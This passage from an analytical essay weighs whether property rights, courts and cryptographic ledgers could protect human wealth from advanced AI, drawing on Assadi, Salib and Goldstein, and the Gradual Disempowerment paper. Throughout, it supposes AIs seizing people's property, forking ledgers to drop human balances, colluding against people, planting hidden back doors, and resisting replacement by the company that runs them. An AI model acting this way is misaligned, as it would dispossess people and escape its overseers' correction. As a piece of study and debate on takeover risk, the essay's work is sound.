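| House | Court can restore title | Taxes or new rules may force a sale | AI can take it by force |
| Shares | Company can reissue them | Managers may dilute them | Company may ignore shareholders |

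Thieves with AI still operate in a world with courts, so the legal system that Srinivasan wants to replace protects most of Alice's wealth from them. If they trick her into signing away all four holdings, her bitcoin is the hardest to recover. The stablecoin's issuer can freeze the stolen tokens if it learns of the theft soon enough, and a court can order the company behind the shares to cancel the old tokens and issue new ones. A thief with the house tokens would still have to get Alice out of the house.

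Many competing AIs pose a different problem, because they could take people's coins without forging any signatures. They could adopt a fork that left out human balances, as Hive left out the balances of Steemit and its supporters in 2020. If AIs did most of the world's trading, Alice's bitcoin on the old ledger could end up like Ethereum Classic, valid but much less valuable. Her wealth would then depend on the AIs having reasons to leave it alone.

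### Would AIs fear being next?

Guive Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that property rights would protect people from superhuman AI. He proposes giving AIs with persistent goals the right to earn wages, hold property and make contracts. People could no longer own such AIs, but they could own land, companies and computing equipment and live on the income. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

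Assadi compares people's position to Alaska's. The other 49 states could amend the US constitution and take Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion, and the Alaskans could not stop them by force. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else's property would become less secure. AIs considering robbing people would have the same worry, even if people no longer produced anything useful. Any AI might be the next victim, and others would invest less if they expected to lose what they built.

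As evidence, Assadi cites the Bolsheviks' seizure of land and factories after 1917. He says in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so those figures overstate the effect of the seizures. The Alaskan example is imperfect too, because Alaskans can vote and have friends and relatives in other states.

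Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that AIs could draw a clear line between those who produce something and those who don't, and rob only the second group. Assadi replied that an AI that is useful today expects a better one to replace it. Once replaced, it would live on its savings, like the people it had robbed, so it would not want to establish the rule that useless owners lose everything. Filan suggested that upgrades might keep AIs useful indefinitely. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains, but nobody knows how to do that.

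A simple model shows how much fear would be enough. Suppose people own a share *h* of the world's wealth, and AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. An AI's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). If the precedent adds *d* to the chance that the AI later loses everything, it gains on average when:

(1 − *d*)/(1 − *h*) > 1, or *d* < *h*

An added risk of slightly more than one percentage point is enough to protect people if they own 1% of the world's wealth, but it has to exceed 50 points if they own half. This calculation leaves out losses from a fight and the damage to investment, both of which would make robbery less attractive. Still, it suggests that deterrence works best once people own little. The danger would be greater earlier, when AIs could already take the property and people still owned most of it.

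The answer then depends on *d*, which could be close to zero if AIs could agree on a rule that applied only to people. Assadi doubts that they could coordinate so well, because AIs can't fully read each other's intentions from their internal workings, and an AI built jointly to enforce a treaty might contain one side's hidden back door. He also sees no natural reason for AIs to unite against people instead of forming various mixed alliances with them. He argues that denying AIs all rights would create such a reason, and that in past slave revolts, rebels often killed free people indiscriminately.

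### Peace through trade

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, recommend similar rights for a different reason. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that current law pushes people and AIs towards conflict. If an AI shares 40% of a company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the first AI has a reason to resist. Threatening to punish the AI achieves little, because it already expects the company to switch it off.

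This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer peace. The numbers below are invented, and the people's result comes first.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **People attack** | 8, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both sides attack and get 1 each, instead of the 5 each would get from mutual peace. A promise of peace doesn't help, because a successful attack would leave nobody able to sue over the broken promise. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose enforceable contracts for small exchanges, such as trading computing time for a cancer drug. If years of such trade are worth more than 3 to each side, mutual peace beats the 8 from a successful attack. That makes peace stable but doesn't guarantee that the two sides reach it, because a side that expects to be attacked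 still gets 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful.

Salib and Goldstein's argument, unlike Assadi's, depends on people having something worth buying. They argue that this could last even after AIs outperform people at every task. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour from research and could inspect a data centre in an hour, while a person needs ten. The AI gains by paying the person up to $1,000 for the inspection, or $100 an hour. But if another copy of the AI costs $2 an hour to run, it could do the inspection for $2, so nobody would pay the person more than 20 cents an hour. Trade could continue at that price, but people couldn't live on it, and the AI would lose little if the trade stopped.

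Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to have property so that courts can use fines to deter them from fraud or violence.

### Exclusion, or ownership without influence

Some critics think AIs would respect each other's property and ignore ours. Lermen points out that countries may benefit from agreements among themselves without extending them to everybody, and he expects AIs to do the same. He compares humans to the Aztecs, who had plenty of gold but weaker weapons than the Spanish. Assadi answers that the conquistadors didn't take everything, and that Indian princes kept some of their lands under British rule. This is only partly reassuring, since a household could lose most of its wealth even if the conquerors left some property alone.

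Roko Mijic, like Assadi, expects machines to protect people's property to strengthen their own. A reader replied to him online that chimpanzees have elaborate societies with alliances and exchanges of favours, but humans never joined those societies and took most of the land. Mijic answered that chimpanzees could not hire humans as faithful agents or invest in human companies, whereas people could have AIs act for them.

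How well such property could protect people from superhuman AI depends partly on whether AIs start inside our institutions or arrive from outside. Assadi's worst case is Tasmania, where 19th-century British settlers shared no legal system with the inhabitants and took everything. He instead expects AIs to join the economy gradually and come to depend on its rules, like a large company that trades alongside an ice cream seller. But a state stronger than both protects the ice cream seller, and if AIs came to run the state, that protection would depend on them.

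*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence even if nothing is seized and no AI plans a takeover. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AIs fill these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and AI-driven businesses can use their growing wealth to shape the rules.

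Compound growth could produce much of this shift by itself. Suppose people start with 99% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while AIs' wealth grows by 20%. After 50 years people would be more than 11 times as rich, but their share would have fallen to 11%. They could afford much more of whatever had become cheap, but AIs could outbid them for land, energy and political influence.

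Alice could then lose her house without anyone breaking a law. If AIs wanted her plot for a data centre, its value might rise from $100,000 to $5 million. A land tax of 3% would then cost her $150,000 a year, so she would probably have to sell. The sale would bring her about $5 million, but other land might have become just as expensive. Her shares could lose value too. If the company doubled the number of shares and gave the new ones to its AI managers, her stake would halve even though every token stayed in her wallet.

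### One system that does not need the ledger

A single dominant AI would have no rivals to learn from its example and no need to trade, and Assadi accepts that his argument fails in this case. He puts the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion, the usual path to such a system, at 5% to 10%. His estimate depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress speeds itself up. He thinks *r* may have about an even chance of exceeding 1 in AI, but that shortages of computing power and new data would slow an explosion. He calls the underlying estimates extremely noisy, so a reader could reasonably choose a much higher figure.

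Such a system could take the power stations, factories and farms directly, without stealing Alice's bitcoin. Her key would still be secure, but she would have nothing to buy. The system could also cut the connections between nodes or switch the nodes off. The stablecoin issuer's bank, the court that protects her shares and the police who protect her house would all be within its reach.

Her property could still survive if the AI chose to respect it. One reply to Lermen described an AI that follows its maker's written instructions, including an instruction to obey national law. Money might then keep its value because the people in charge already had plenty of it and had no reason to abolish it. Lermen doubts that rules written for chatbots would still govern a superintelligence. He also doubts that an AI that cared about humanity's interests would preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed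 when it took over. In either case, ordinary bank deposits would be about as safe as bitcoin, because both would depend on the AI's goals for protection.

### What cryptography adds to incentives

Cryptography improves most on a well-kept land registry when AIs mostly want property to survive but would steal quietly if they could. An AI that could secretly edit one bank's database would have less reason to worry about setting a precedent than one that had to persuade thousands of computers to adopt a new record. A public fork would alert every other owner, and Assadi's argument depends on that warning. Other owners get no such warning from the ledger when an AI deceives Alice into signing, because the theft looks like an ordinary payment.

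Cryptography could also help people keep their promises to AIs. An AI might refuse to trade if it expected a future parliament to confiscate its savings, and bitcoin in self-custody would be harder to confiscate than a bank account. A ledger doesn't require a keyholder to be a legal person, so an AI could hold coins before any country gave it rights.

That independence conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's plan to discipline AIs through their property. A court can't easily fine an AI whose coins it can't reach, and it can't imprison the AI for refusing to sign a transfer. As a possible compromise, the AI could lock a deposit in a contract that lets an agreed group of judges seize it after a ruling. The AI would then have something to lose, but people would again depend on the judges being honest and keeping their keys safe.

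The ledger does not record whether a key belongs to a person or a machine, so good privacy tools could make it difficult for AIs to identify people and exclude them. But AIs could exclude people without identifying them, by adopting a rule that every payment must include the answer to a problem too hard for an unaided person to solve in time. People would then need an AI's help to spend their own bitcoin.
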